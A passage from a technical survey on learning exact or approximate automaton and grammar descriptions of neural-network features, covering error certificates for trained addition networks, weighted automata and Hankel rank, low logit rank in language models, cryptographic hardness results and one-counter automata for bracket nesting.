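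| Bits per number | Held-out examples | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Median errors per faulty network | Fewest examples that expose all faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 | 40 |

At ten bits, no two of the ten faulty networks made a mistake on the same held-out example. Each example can therefore expose at most one of them, so exposing all ten takes at least ten examples, and ten well-chosen ones are enough. At twelve bits, 40 of the 44 faulty networks had errors that did not overlap.

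Choosing the ten examples requires knowing where the errors are. Someone drawing held-out examples at random would need 3,010,601 of them, or 95.7% of the set, for a 95% chance of finding an error in each of the ten networks. The number is this large mainly because the errors are rare, and less because they lack overlap. At least one network made only one mistake, and a 95% chance of finding one particular example requires drawing 95% of the set.

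The errors were not spread evenly, so a tester could do somewhat better by focusing on certain types of input. At ten bits, 65 of the 72 inputs that exposed a faulty network were either correct sums or sums with a mistake in one of the three highest bits. These types make up a third of the held-out examples. But some networks made only one error on them, so random testing would still have to cover at least 95% of this smaller set. At twelve bits, one faulty network made no errors on these types.

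### Do the bounds matter for trained networks?

The theorems hold for every target function, but they describe a worst case in which someone builds the rivals on purpose. Separate errors can also arise without this construction, since the addition networks had no inserted patterns and almost all of the faulty ones still failed on different inputs. However, the experiment does not show that certificates for trained networks grow exponentially. Ten faulty networks can never require more than ten examples, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis draw no conclusion about longer inputs from three lengths. Networks whose errors did not overlap in the held-out set might also share errors on other inputs.

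Training might also favour simple functions and rarely produce the awkward rivals. If a researcher could show that training never produces certain functions, the description class would shrink and shorter certificates might suffice. The held-out tests offer some support, since 149 of the 150 networks made no errors at eight bits, 140 at ten and 106 at twelve. But this means that nearly 30% of the twelve-bit networks that had passed both checks were wrong somewhere. Networks without held-out errors may also be wrong on other inputs, because the held-out set at ten bits contains only about 0.15% of all possible inputs. There is less reason for optimism about a neural feature, since nobody trained it to match a known rule such as addition.

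An equivalence query that compared each faulty network with true addition would return an error immediately, with no need to search for one. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found the errors by running each network on millions of inputs and comparing its answers with a known rule. Their experiment shows how useful a source of counterexamples would be, but they did not test one that needed less computation than exhaustive checking.

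The bounds also assume that the researcher sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who has a model's weights already has a complete specification of each feature, so the remaining task is to prove that a shorter description matches it. In the transformers built for the theorem, the extra head would probably be easy to spot, because it acts on the output through the largest weights that the number format allows. The faulty addition networks had no such added part. The experiment did not use their internal computations to look for errors, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether doing so would help.

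## Graded activations and weighted automata

The counting bounds assume that each query returns one bit, but the model computes a number at every token, and the threshold discards most of that information. For example, two features can be active on the same strings, one always at a value of 3 and the other at a value that rises with every "if" in the text. A learner who only asks whether the activation exceeds t cannot tell them apart. If the learner keeps the numbers, the task is to identify the function f that gives each string its activation. A correct description of f also determines the feature's language L, because applying the threshold to f gives L.

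### Automata that output numbers

A weighted automaton is a finite-state machine in which every transition has a weight, and every state has an initial weight and a final weight. Several transitions can leave a state on the same symbol, so many paths may read the same string. The value of a path is the product of its weights, including the initial weight of its first state and the final weight of its last. The value of a string is the sum over all paths that read it. Balle and Mohri, in their survey *Learning Weighted Automata*, also write this as a product of matrices:

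f(w₁w₂…w_m) = α · A(w₁) · A(w₂) · … · A(w_m) · β.

Here α is the row of initial weights, β is the column of final weights, and A(w₁) is the table of transition weights for the symbol w₁.

A weighted automaton with two states can count the a's in a string of a's and b's. Every path starts in state 1 and ends in state 2. Both states have a loop of weight 1 on each symbol, and another transition of weight 1 leads from state 1 to state 2 on an a. A path can make that move at any a in the string, so there is one path for each a, and their values add up to the count. No ordinary finite automaton can do this, even with a number attached to each state, because an automaton with n states can output at most n different values.

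### Rank as the number of states

The Hankel matrix of f has a row for every prefix u and a column for every suffix v, and its entry is the activation on the combined string, f(uv). It is an infinite version of the observation table in L*, with numbers in place of yes and no. For the number of a's, one corner looks like this:

| Prefix | (empty) | a | aa | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
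| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| aa | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The third row is twice the second minus the first. Every row of the infinite matrix is a combination of the first two, because each entry is the number of a's in u plus the number in v. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows that can be scaled and added to produce all the others, so this matrix has rank 2.

Carlyle and Paz proved in 1971, and Fliess in 1974, that some weighted automaton computes f if and only if the Hankel matrix of f has finite rank. The number of states in the smallest such automaton equals the rank. One direction follows from the matrix formula. For an automaton with n states, f(uv) is the product of a row of n numbers determined by the prefix u and a column of n numbers determined by the suffix v, so the rank is at most n.

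To prove the converse, we choose n prefixes whose rows span all the others, starting with the empty string, and make each one a state. The row for a chosen prefix followed by the symbol a is a linear combination of the n chosen rows, and its coefficients are the transition weights on a. The final weight of a state is the activation on its prefix. A prefix needs a new state only if its row is not a linear combination of the rows already chosen, whereas in Myhill and Nerode's theorem it needs one whenever its row differs from all of them.

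A weighted automaton can be much smaller than a deterministic finite automaton, even for a feature whose only values are 0 and 1. A feature that is active when the twentieth token from the end is "if" needs 2²⁰ states as a deterministic finite automaton but only 21 as a weighted automaton. Each path through the weighted automaton stays in a start state until it leaves on one "if", then counts twenty tokens, including that "if". It contributes 1 to the sum only if the string ends there. At most one path can do this, so the value is always 0 or 1.

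### What the rectifier does to the rank

The number of a's minus the number of b's also has rank 2. Replacing its negative values with zero makes the rank infinite. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) prove this in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, using only prefixes made of a's and suffixes made of b's. On i a's followed by j b's, the rectified difference is max(0, i − j):

| Prefix | (empty) | b | bb | bbb |
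|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aa | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| aaa | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

After the first row, each row has a nonzero entry in a column where all the rows above it have zeros, so no row is a linear combination of those above it. With up to n a's and n b's, the rank is n, so it grows without limit as n increases. A context window caps the rank, but GPT-2's 1,024 tokens still fit prefixes of up to 512 a's and suffixes of up to 512 b's, so a weighted automaton that is correct on every string in the window needs at least 512 states.

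Sparse-autoencoder features usually end in a step that sets the encoder's output z to 0 unless z exceeds a threshold θ. If z were the difference between two token counts, a two-state weighted automaton could compute it, but no finite weighted automaton could compute the activation. A learner with access to the model's internal vectors can avoid this problem by reading z before this step, identifying it, and then applying the threshold.

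Reducing the activation to yes or no has the same effect. The function that is 1 when a string has more a's than b's and 0 otherwise also has a triangular matrix of infinite rank, and its language is not regular (recognising it takes an automaton with a counter). Merrill and colleagues construct a function of rank at most 7 that is positive exactly on strings of n a's followed by n b's, for any n. On strings of a's followed by b's, its value is 0.5 minus twice the squared difference between the two counts, and on all other strings it is −0.5. A small weighted automaton followed by a threshold can therefore recognise a language that no finite automaton can.

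Another way around the rectifier is to change the arithmetic. Suppose the value of a path is the sum of its weights instead of their product, and the value of a string is the largest of its path values instead of their total. Two states can then compute the rectified difference, with one staying at 0 and the other adding 1 for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. However, the link between rank and number of states relies on subtraction and division, which this arithmetic does not allow in general. *Feasability of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (2023), which studies such alternatives, notes that efficient learning is known to be possible under certain conditions on the automaton or the arithmetic.

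### Learning from values

In this setting the learner's basic question is a value query, which returns f(w) for a chosen string w. An equivalence query proposes a weighted automaton and returns a string on which its value is wrong, if there is one. Beimel, Bergadano and colleagues (2000), in *Learning functions represented as multiplicity automata* (another name for weighted automata), start from the rank theorem and derive a simple algorithm that learns f exactly from these two kinds of query. Balle and Mohri describe a version that closely resembles L*:

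1. Keep a set of prefixes and a set of suffixes, and fill in the table of values, including a row for each prefix extended by one symbol.
2. If the row of an extended prefix is not a combination of the rows of the current prefixes, add it to them. Repeat until every extension is a combination.
3. Solve the linear equations for the transition weights and propose the resulting automaton.
4. Given a counterexample, remove its longest beginning that is already in the set of prefixes, and also remove the next symbol. Add what remains, and every ending of it, to the suffixes. Then return to step 1.

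One example is a feature whose activation f is 1 plus the number of a's in the string. The learner starts with the empty string as its only prefix and suffix, and finds that f is 1 on the empty string, 2 on "a" and 1 on "b". With only one column, the row for "a" is twice the row for the empty string, so the first hypothesis has one state and doubles the activation at every a. It predicts 4 for "aa", but the actual activation is 3.

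The learner takes the suffix "a" from this counterexample and adds it as a column. The rows are now (1, 2) for the empty string and (2, 3) for "a". Neither is a multiple of the other, so "a" becomes a second state. The row for "aa" is (3, 4), which is twice (2, 3) minus (1, 2). The symbol "b" leaves every row unchanged. These equations give a two-state automaton that is correct on every string. The learner uses eight value queries and two equivalence queries in total.

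Each counterexample raises the rank of the table by at least one, so the number of equivalence queries grows in proportion to the true rank n. With k symbols and counterexamples of length at most m, the number of value queries is on the order of kn²m, or kn² log m with a better treatment of counterexamples. As before, a large alphabet requires many queries. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, a table with two prefixes and two suffixes has 201,032 entries.

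A known limit on the rank makes equivalence queries unnecessary, as a limit on the number of states did for finite automata. Balle and Mohri show that if the rank is n, prefixes and suffixes shorter than n contain all the information in the infinite matrix. The strings to query join a prefix and a suffix, with at most one symbol between them, so the longest has 2n − 1 symbols. For n = 2 over the symbols a and b, there are 15 strings to query.

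Without such a limit, value queries alone are no safer than membership queries, because the feature could still differ on a single string the learner hasn't queried. *Weighted automata are compact and actively learnable* (2020) points out that random sampling can replace the equivalence query and give a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. This guarantee again depends on the distribution of test strings. But a learner who reads z instead of the rectified activation might do better than the worst case, because z can rise on strings that nearly activate the feature, and the learner can use those increases to guide its search.

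A more restrictive kind of machine allows at most one path for each string, so the string's value is a single product of weights. *An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) gives an algorithm that learns these machines by assigning two prefixes to the same state when their rows are proportional. Such machines suit probabilities, which multiply along a text, but not counts. In the table for the number of a's, no two distinct rows are proportional, so such a machine would need infinitely many states.

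### Rounding and values near the threshold

The algorithm relies on exact equations between rows, so the rounding in a real model can create false states and very large weights. In the example, suppose the value for "ba" comes back as 2.001 instead of 2. The row for b is then (1, 2.001), which is no longer a multiple of the row for the empty string, (1, 2). If the learner examines b before a, it adds a false state for b. It then has to write the row for a, (2, 3), as 1,002 times the row for the empty string minus 1,000 times the row for b.

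Balle and Mohri explain that this is normal, because random errors generally give a low-rank matrix the highest rank its size allows. The standard fix is the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent components ordered by size. The learner keeps the largest few, treats the rest as noise, and solves for the weights by least squares. If it keeps the right number, the errors in the weights shrink in proportion to the errors in the table.

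The result is still an approximation, and small errors can build up over a long string because the weights multiply. If the factor at each token is 1.001 instead of 1, the value is about 2.8 times too large after 1,024 tokens. The learner must also decide which components are noise, and a small component could reflect real but rare behaviour of the feature.

Matching a feature's activations exactly may be the wrong goal. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the next number after 256 is 258. A feature that stores a count in this format therefore does not have the rank of 2 that an exact count has. An automaton that matched its outputs exactly would need extra states to reproduce the rounding, and those states would not help explain what the feature responds to.

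An approximation of z can still identify L exactly if z is never too close to the threshold θ. If the learned values are always within η of z, and z is always at least η away from θ, then both are above θ on exactly the same strings. Both conditions are hard to establish because they concern every string, and nothing in training keeps z away from θ. Gemma Scope's activations are either 0 or greater than θ, but z can be just below θ on one string and just above it on another. Rounding can change the answer on such strings.

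The threshold also makes descriptions harder to compare. Two weighted automata with n and m states compute the same function if they agree on every string shorter than n + m, so a program can check whether they are equivalent. But a known result on probabilistic automata, a special case of weighted ones, shows that no program can decide for every such automaton whether its value ever exceeds a given threshold. So if strings can be of any length, even someone with an exact formula for z may be unable to determine whether the feature is ever active.

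### The low rank of language models' outputs

There is evidence of approximately low rank in real models, but it concerns their final outputs. At each step, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these logits into probabilities for the next token. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) arranges the logits in a matrix closely related to the Hankel matrix. Each row stands for the beginning of a text, or history, and each column stands for a continuation, or future, together with one candidate for the token after it. The entry is that token's logit given the history followed by the future.

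They computed parts of this matrix for OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, Llama and Gemma models of about 1 billion, and Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer. The largest parts had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, with the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The singular values, which measure the size of each component, fell off as a power law, with the i-th roughly proportional to 1/i^α. The exponent α was slightly above 1/2 for most of the matrices. It was 0.536 for the larger OLMo model, and 0.374 for the smaller one before training.

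When the exponent α is above 1/2, any given relative accuracy needs only a fixed rank, however large the matrix becomes, whereas below 1/2 the required rank grows with the matrix. Golowich and colleagues expect the pattern to continue for far larger matrices, because it barely changed when they used between 2 and 16 times fewer entries. However, the exponent is so close to 1/2 that the error falls very slowly as the rank increases. By their formula, the relative error at rank r shrinks as r^(1/2 − α), which is r^(−0.036) for the larger OLMo model, so halving the error would take a rank about 230 million times higher.

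The approximate relations between rows hold beyond the futures used to find them. When Golowich and colleagues shuffled the tokens of all the futures into nonsense, many of the same relations between histories remained. They used these relations to continue a text without running the model on it during generation. They expressed the text's row as a combination of other histories' rows, then ran the model on those histories and combined the logits in the same proportions. Over 250 continuations of 15 tokens, the predictions were closer to the model's own than an earlier training checkpoint's were. The method also worked when the other histories were nonsense, though less accurately.

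If the rank is exactly d, the model is equivalent to a machine that keeps a vector of d numbers and multiplies it by a matrix for each token it reads. This is a weighted automaton with a list of outputs, except that its matrices may depend on the position in the text. Random samples of its text are not enough to learn it efficiently, because even a rank-2 model can encode parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Golowich and colleagues therefore let the learner query the logits after any text it chooses, and prove that it can then learn an approximation in polynomial time.

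Golowich, Liu and Shetty extended this to approximately low rank in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025). For each position, their algorithm picks a set of basis histories and a small set of futures to test them on. It draws texts from the model and tries to express each one's logits as a combination of the basis histories' logits. It chooses the coefficients for all positions together with a linear program, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints. The program keeps the coefficients small, since errors would otherwise grow exponentially with length. The algorithm then checks the combinations on fresh futures drawn from the model. If a check fails, it adds the failing future to its set and starts again. Each failure reveals a new direction in a space of d dimensions, so this happens only about d times per position, up to logarithmic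 factors.

The output is a program that generates text with nearly the same probabilities as the model. A simplified version, run on a model with 8 million parameters trained on children's stories, produced readable but clumsy stories at rank 4,000. But the theorem requires the average error at rank d to fall as fast as 1/d^C for some large constant C. The error measured on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model fell as about 1/d^0.1, so halving it requires roughly a thousand times the rank.

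Both results approximate a whole model's output distribution. To describe one internal feature, the method would need the matrix with entries z(uv) to have approximately low rank. The measurements on logits do not establish this, because a feature that has little influence on the logits could have a high-rank matrix even if the logits' matrix has low rank. The learner would also need a source of test strings. A language model can generate them, but a feature does not define a distribution over texts, so the learner would have to use the model's distribution or choose another.

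Finally, the guarantee would have to cover the strings on which the feature is active, even if they are rare. As with random testing, a description can have a tiny average error and still be wrong on all of those strings.

### From attention to a weighted automaton

Another approach is to derive a weighted automaton from the transformer's equations. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) consider a transformer with a single attention layer, no MLP and no information about token positions. Attention gives each token a positive score and outputs the average of the tokens' value vectors, weighted by those scores. A recurrent network can compute this by keeping the total score T and the weighted average c of the tokens so far. When a token arrives with score s and value v, the network updates c to (T·c + s·v)/(T + s), then T to T + s. As written, the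 construction mistakenly divides by the total again at the end. Outputting c directly corrects this.

The more serious restriction is that each token's score must be known when the token arrives. In attention, the scores depend on a query vector computed from the current last token, so every new token can change the scores of all earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues build their recurrent network for one fixed query. In their one-layer model, one could keep a separate total and average for each possible last token, or 50,257 pairs for GPT-2's vocabulary. In a deeper model, the query depends on the whole text so far, so one pair per last token is no longer enough.

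The next step converts the recurrent network into a weighted automaton. It fills in a Hankel matrix whose rows and columns are labelled by all strings of up to θ symbols (here θ is a length, not a feature's threshold), keeps the r largest components, and solves for the automaton's weights. If the matrix has rank r, the automaton is exact on all strings of up to θ symbols. Otherwise, the error depends on the components left out.

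Attention can make the required r large. Merrill and colleagues report that an idealised form of self-attention computes functions beyond any weighted automaton, and averaging shows how this can happen. If all scores are equal, attention can compute the fraction of a's in a string, which is i/(i + j) for i a's followed by j b's. For i and j from 1 to n, these values form a matrix of rank n, so r must be at least n. But the fraction exceeds 1/2 exactly when the string has more a's than b's, and the difference between the two counts has rank 2. So a small weighted automaton can determine when a feature is active even if no small one can compute its activation.

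The matrix is also far too large for a realistic vocabulary. It has on the order of k^(2θ) entries, where k is the number of symbols. With GPT-2's tokens and θ = 2, it has about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ entries and guarantees agreement only on strings of up to two tokens. Agarwal and colleagues name this exponential growth as the main obstacle and have not run the method on a real transformer. Beimel and colleagues' approach fills in only the rows and columns needed to reach full rank, but it needs counterexamples to find them.

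## Features that count or track nesting

A two-state weighted automaton can compute the number of opening brackets in a text minus the number of closing ones. The result is 0 for both "()" and ")(", although only "()" is properly nested. To recognise proper nesting, an automaton also has to detect any closing bracket that has no matching opening bracket before it.

Let the bracket feature be active on a string if every closing bracket closes an earlier opening one and no bracket is still open at the end. Other tokens make no difference. The feature is active on the empty string, unlike in the if–then example, because the empty string leaves no bracket open. This convention saves a state in the automata below.

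### Why no finite automaton is enough

The bracket feature's language is not regular, because each number of open brackets has its own Myhill–Nerode class. This also shows where to look for an error in any proposed automaton. Suppose the automaton has n states. Among the n + 1 prefixes consisting of 0, 1, …, n opening brackets, at least two, with i and j brackets (i < j), must lead to the same state. If i closing brackets are added to both, the automaton gives the same answer for both strings, but the feature is active only on the first, because the second still has j − i open brackets. The automaton is therefore wrong on at least one of the two strings, and neither is longer than 2n − 1 tokens.

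A depth limit makes the language regular. Suppose the feature can track only four open brackets and stays inactive for the rest of the text once a fifth opens inside them. Six states are then enough:

| State | Active? | next on "(" | next on ")" |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing open | yes | 1 open | broken |
| 1 open | no | 2 open | nothing open |
| 2 open | no | 3 open | 1 open |
| 3 open | no | 4 open | 2 open |
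| 4 open | no | broken | 3 open |
| broken | no | broken | broken |

Every other token leaves the state unchanged. No smaller automaton works, because d closing brackets make the feature active if and only if exactly d brackets were open.

### L* never finishes

L* does not know whether the feature has a depth limit. Leave out the other tokens, and suppose that each equivalence query returns a shortest counterexample. The first hypothesis has two states, one for active and one for inactive. It wrongly accepts "))", because it treats an unmatched closing bracket like an opening one. After that, the hypotheses follow a regular pattern:

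| States | Deepest nesting accepted | Shortest counterexample | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | (()) | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | ((())) | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | (((()))) | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | ((((())))) | 10 |

The three-state hypothesis treats "((" as broken because the learner's table has only two columns, the empty suffix and ")", and neither completes the string. The counterexample "(())" leads the learner to add "))" as a column, which separates "((" from the broken strings. But "(((" is now treated as broken, and the same error recurs at every greater depth.

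If the feature has a limit of four, L* stops at the six-state automaton. Otherwise, it continues as long as it receives counterexamples. In that case, a learner that has tested every string of up to m tokens ends with ⌊m/2⌋ + 2 states, up to 514 for GPT-2's full window.

### What blocks a search for grammars

A learner could search for context-free grammars instead of automata, but no program can determine in general when to stop the search. Equivalence of context-free grammars is undecidable, so even with a grammar for the feature, no program could answer every equivalence query correctly.

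Grammars also lack the direct link between answers and states that L* uses, where two prefixes with different rows must lead to different states. A yes or no answer about a whole string does not reveal which placeholder in the grammar produced which part of it, and many different grammars can generate the same language.

Suppose, though, that a teacher did supply correct counterexamples. Computing time would still be an obstacle. Kearns and Valiant showed that finite automata are hard to learn from random examples alone, a difficulty that Angluin's L* removes by using membership queries. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, a conference paper of 1991 with a journal version in 1995, proved that for context-free grammars membership queries do not remove it. Their theorem holds if at least one of these problems has no efficient solution:

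- deciding whether a number is a square modulo a composite number (the quadratic residue problem);
- inverting RSA encryption;
- factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

The proof turns a successful learner into a codebreaker.

1. Start with a public-key system that encrypts single bits and resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. In such an attack, the attacker can request the decryption of any ciphertexts it likes. It then receives a new ciphertext and has to guess the bit inside without further requests. Naor and Yung built the first system of this kind, and later versions can rest on any of the three assumptions.
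2. Let the language to be learned be the set of ciphertexts that decrypt to 1. A membership query is then a request for a decryption. The attacker can also produce labelled random examples, by encrypting random bits with the public key.
3. Give the learner the new ciphertext as the string to classify. If the learner is right with probability at least 3/4, the attacker has broken the system.

Therefore, no efficient learner can exist for a description class that expresses decryption compactly. To show that grammars can express it compactly, Angluin and Kharitonov build on a construction that repeats the ciphertext many times in the input. Because a small automaton cannot remember a whole ciphertext, it reads one bit from each copy and carries out the calculation step by step.

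The learner may also query strings whose copies do not match, and the attacker has to answer without the secret key. A small grammar can accept all such strings, since one position where two copies differ is enough, so the attacker can always answer "yes". A small deterministic automaton cannot check every position, so the argument does not apply to deterministic automata, and L* remains efficient for them.

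The languages in this construction are regular, so L* could identify them, but their automata can be exponentially larger than their grammars. Equivalence queries do not help. Random examples can replace them in any efficient exact learner, which would give an efficient predictor of the kind the theorem rules out. The theorem concerns the worst grammars in the class, so a simple grammar such as the one for brackets may still be easy to find.

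### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice problems. Much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers. The findings do not concern factoring, RSA or quadratic residues. Claims on social media that RSA had been broken were false, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

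A separate discovery is harder to assess because its details are secret. In early December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that weaken some cryptography now in use. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, two common bases for encryption, are both affected. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites a *Financial Times* report that RSA is not affected.

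The NSA's new advisory still permits RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. But Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that the agency's earlier guidance contained the same rule, so its inclusion reveals little.

Therefore, no published finding refutes any of the three assumptions, although the secret finding leaves some doubt about RSA. Even a practical attack on RSA keys of a certain size would not refute the RSA assumption, which concerns how the required time grows with key length. The hardness theorem would lose its basis only if all three problems had efficient solutions, which a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for ordinary computers would provide.

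### Adding one counter

The theorem does not rule out smaller classes that still include the bracket feature. A deterministic one-counter automaton is a finite automaton with a counter that holds a non-negative whole number. Its next state and the change to its counter depend on the current state, the token and whether the counter is at zero. It can add one to the counter, subtract one, reset it to zero or leave it unchanged.

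Three states are enough for the bracket feature at every depth. In the state "open", the counter holds the number of open brackets beyond the first:

| State | Counter | Active? | on "(" | on ")" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 0 | yes | go to open | go to broken |
| open | 0 | no | stay, add 1 | go to closed |
| open | above 0 | no | stay, add 1 | stay, subtract 1 |
| broken | 0 | no | stay | stay |

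On "(())", the automaton moves from closed to open, raises its counter to 1, lowers it to 0 and returns to closed. The counter leaves out the outermost bracket because the rules check its value only before each token. If it included that bracket, the automaton could not determine, on reading ")", whether that token closed the last open bracket.

*Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (Penelle and Sreejith, 2025) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for learning these automata. It uses membership queries and equivalence queries that return a shortest counterexample. Earlier algorithms could need exponential time, and most also used queries for the counter's value after a given string, which only someone who has the automaton can answer. Running a language model on a string gives an activation, but nothing in the activation is labelled as a counter.

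The earlier algorithms took exponential time because most of them ran L* on longer and longer strings until the resulting finite automaton showed a repeating structure. That structure can take a long time to appear. In one of Penelle and Sreejith's examples, a string consists of n a's, a marker for some prime p, n − 1 b's and a final a. It is in the language if p divides n.

Suppose the possible primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7. A one-counter automaton can count the a's and, after reading the marker, follow a cycle of length p while the b's bring the counter down. The four cycles have 17 states in total. A finite automaton has to track the remainder of n for all four primes while it reads the a's, because any of the markers could follow. Its states therefore repeat only every 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210 a's.

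Penelle and Sreejith's algorithm, OL*, also begins by running L* up to a certain string length. It then looks for a sequence of states that could represent a single state with different counter values. For the bracket feature, L* produces a chain with one state per depth:

1. The shortest string that leads to depth 12, say, consists of twelve opening brackets. OL* splits such a string into a beginning, a repeated part and an end. Here the repeated part can be "(". Repeating it more or fewer times leads to depths 10, 11, 12, 13 and so on.
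2. OL* gives all the states in this sequence the same colour.
3. It then reads the same token from every state in the sequence. An opening bracket moves each state one place up the sequence and a closing bracket moves it one place down, so no new colour is necessary.
4. The colour becomes a state of the one-counter automaton, and the two shifts become "add 1" and "subtract 1". OL* copies the shallow states as they are and leaves the counter at zero in them.

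The shortest string can often be split in several ways, and it is not clear in advance which one matches a real counter. OL* tries them all and discards any that needs too many colours or produces an automaton that disagrees with the chain. If the final equivalence query fails, OL* starts again with a higher guess for the number of states.

The result can have more states than necessary, but only polynomially more. A language can have several smallest one-counter automata, and finding even one is NP-hard if each token must always change the counter in the same way.

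The method is impractical here even though it runs in polynomial time. By the formulas in the proof, even the first guess, of one state, requires a finite automaton that is correct on all strings up to a length of at least 5.8 × 10¹⁸ tokens. For the bracket feature, this automaton would have about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ states. A learner could try much shorter strings and rely on the equivalence query to catch a wrong result, but success would no longer be guaranteed. Shortest counterexamples are also hard to obtain from a network, because this requires ruling out errors on every shorter string.

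### When the token fixes the stack action

A counter is enough for one type of bracket. With both round and square brackets, the feature should be inactive on "([)]", so the automaton has to store the order in which the brackets opened. A pushdown automaton does this with a stack, a list where it can add a symbol (push) or remove the most recent one (pop). In a visibly pushdown automaton, the current token alone determines whether the automaton pushes, pops or leaves the stack unchanged. For brackets, it pushes on every opening token and pops on every closing token.

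This restriction makes the depth visible in the string, so a learner can calculate it without queries. The learner can also use the matching brackets to turn each string into a tree, as da Silva and Yovine did to learn grammars by querying a transformer. A deterministic tree automaton that works from the leaves to the root has a unique smallest form, so L* can work on trees much as it does on strings. The number of queries is polynomial in the size of the tree automaton and the counterexamples. Visibly pushdown automata themselves have no efficient minimisation method unless P = NP.

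If the stack holds only copies of one symbol, it is a counter, and the result is a visibly one-counter automaton. Comparing two candidate descriptions then becomes much cheaper. Mathew, Penelle and Sreejith (2024), in *Learning Real-Time One-Counter Automata Using Polynomially Many Queries*, consider automata with up to K states and no resets:

| What the two automata have in common | Time to compare them, roughly |
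|---|---|
| nothing | K²⁶ |
| the same counter value on every string | K⁵ |
| every token has a fixed effect on the counter | K³ |

For ten states, K²⁶ is 10²⁶, whereas K³ is 1,000. The learning algorithm MinOCA needs polynomially many queries, including queries for counter values, but it must also solve an NP-hard problem with a constraint solver. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* (Guha, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the solver with a faster method that merges states but does not always find the smallest automaton. In tests on randomly generated visibly one-counter automata, the state-merging method learned most of those with up to 60 states and nearly half of those with 100, while MinOCA failed on most of those with more than 20. Both algorithms ask for counter values, but for visibly one-counter automata the learner can work these out from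 the string.

The bracket feature needs a small adjustment to fit this class. Every opening bracket, including the outermost, must now add one, so the automaton again cannot detect when the last bracket has just closed. The learner can solve this by adding an end marker to each string in its records. For example, it runs the model on "(())" and records the answer for "(())" followed by the marker. The automaton can then check for zero when it reads the marker, and three states are enough.

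Mathew and colleagues prove that two such automata with at most K states either agree on every string or disagree on one of at most 4K(K + K²) symbols, which is 144 for K = 3. A learner who knows K therefore knows the length at which it can stop testing. No program can compute such a length for grammars in general. For K = 3, testing every string of brackets up to that length would still take more than 10⁴³ queries.

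Learning also requires knowing what each token does to the stack. GPT-2 has single tokens for "()" and "))", and "))" closes two brackets at once. Penelle and Sreejith define a variant of their automata that can change the counter by up to m at each token, and convert it into an ordinary one with at most m times as many states. But if the feature ignores some brackets, such as those in emoticons, a fixed rule for each token may not match what the feature tracks, even if it correctly describes the nesting in the text.

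### Pieces of text that fit the same contexts

Some classes can be learned without knowing which tokens open and close nesting. Their learning algorithms compare substrings by context (the text on both sides), whereas L* compares prefixes only by what can follow them.

In 2007, Alexander Clark and Rémi Eyraud showed how to learn substitutable languages from positive examples alone. A language is substitutable if any two nonempty substrings that share one context share all their contexts. Whenever two substrings appear in the same context, the learner lets the same placeholder produce both, and it updates its grammar in polynomial time. This does not conflict with Gold's theorem, because many finite languages are not substitutable. For example, the language containing only "x" and "x x" is not, because a substitutable language with both strings must also contain every longer string of x's.

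The bracket feature's language is not substitutable. The feature is active on "(())" and "()()", in which "()" and ")(" appear between the same two outer brackets. The learner would therefore infer that ")(" can replace "()" anywhere, and wrongly predict that the feature is active on ")(" alone.

In 2010, Clark extended L* to languages with congruential grammars, a class that includes every regular language and the language of balanced brackets. A grammar is congruential if all the strings that any one placeholder can produce fit exactly the same contexts. The bracket language has such a grammar because adding or removing a balanced piece never changes whether the rest is balanced. The learner uses membership queries to test whether strings fit the same contexts, and equivalence queries to get counterexamples. It takes polynomial time in the size of the grammar and the counterexamples.

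Suppose the learner has seen the feature active on "()". Splitting this string in different ways gives three useful contexts: nothing on either side, "(" before, and ")" after. The learner tests the empty string, both brackets and all pairs of brackets in these contexts:

| Substring | Active alone? | Active after "("? | Active before ")"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | no |
| ( | no | no | yes |
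| ) | no | yes | no |
| | yes | no | no |
| )( | no | no | no |
| (( | no | no | no |
| )) | no | no | no |

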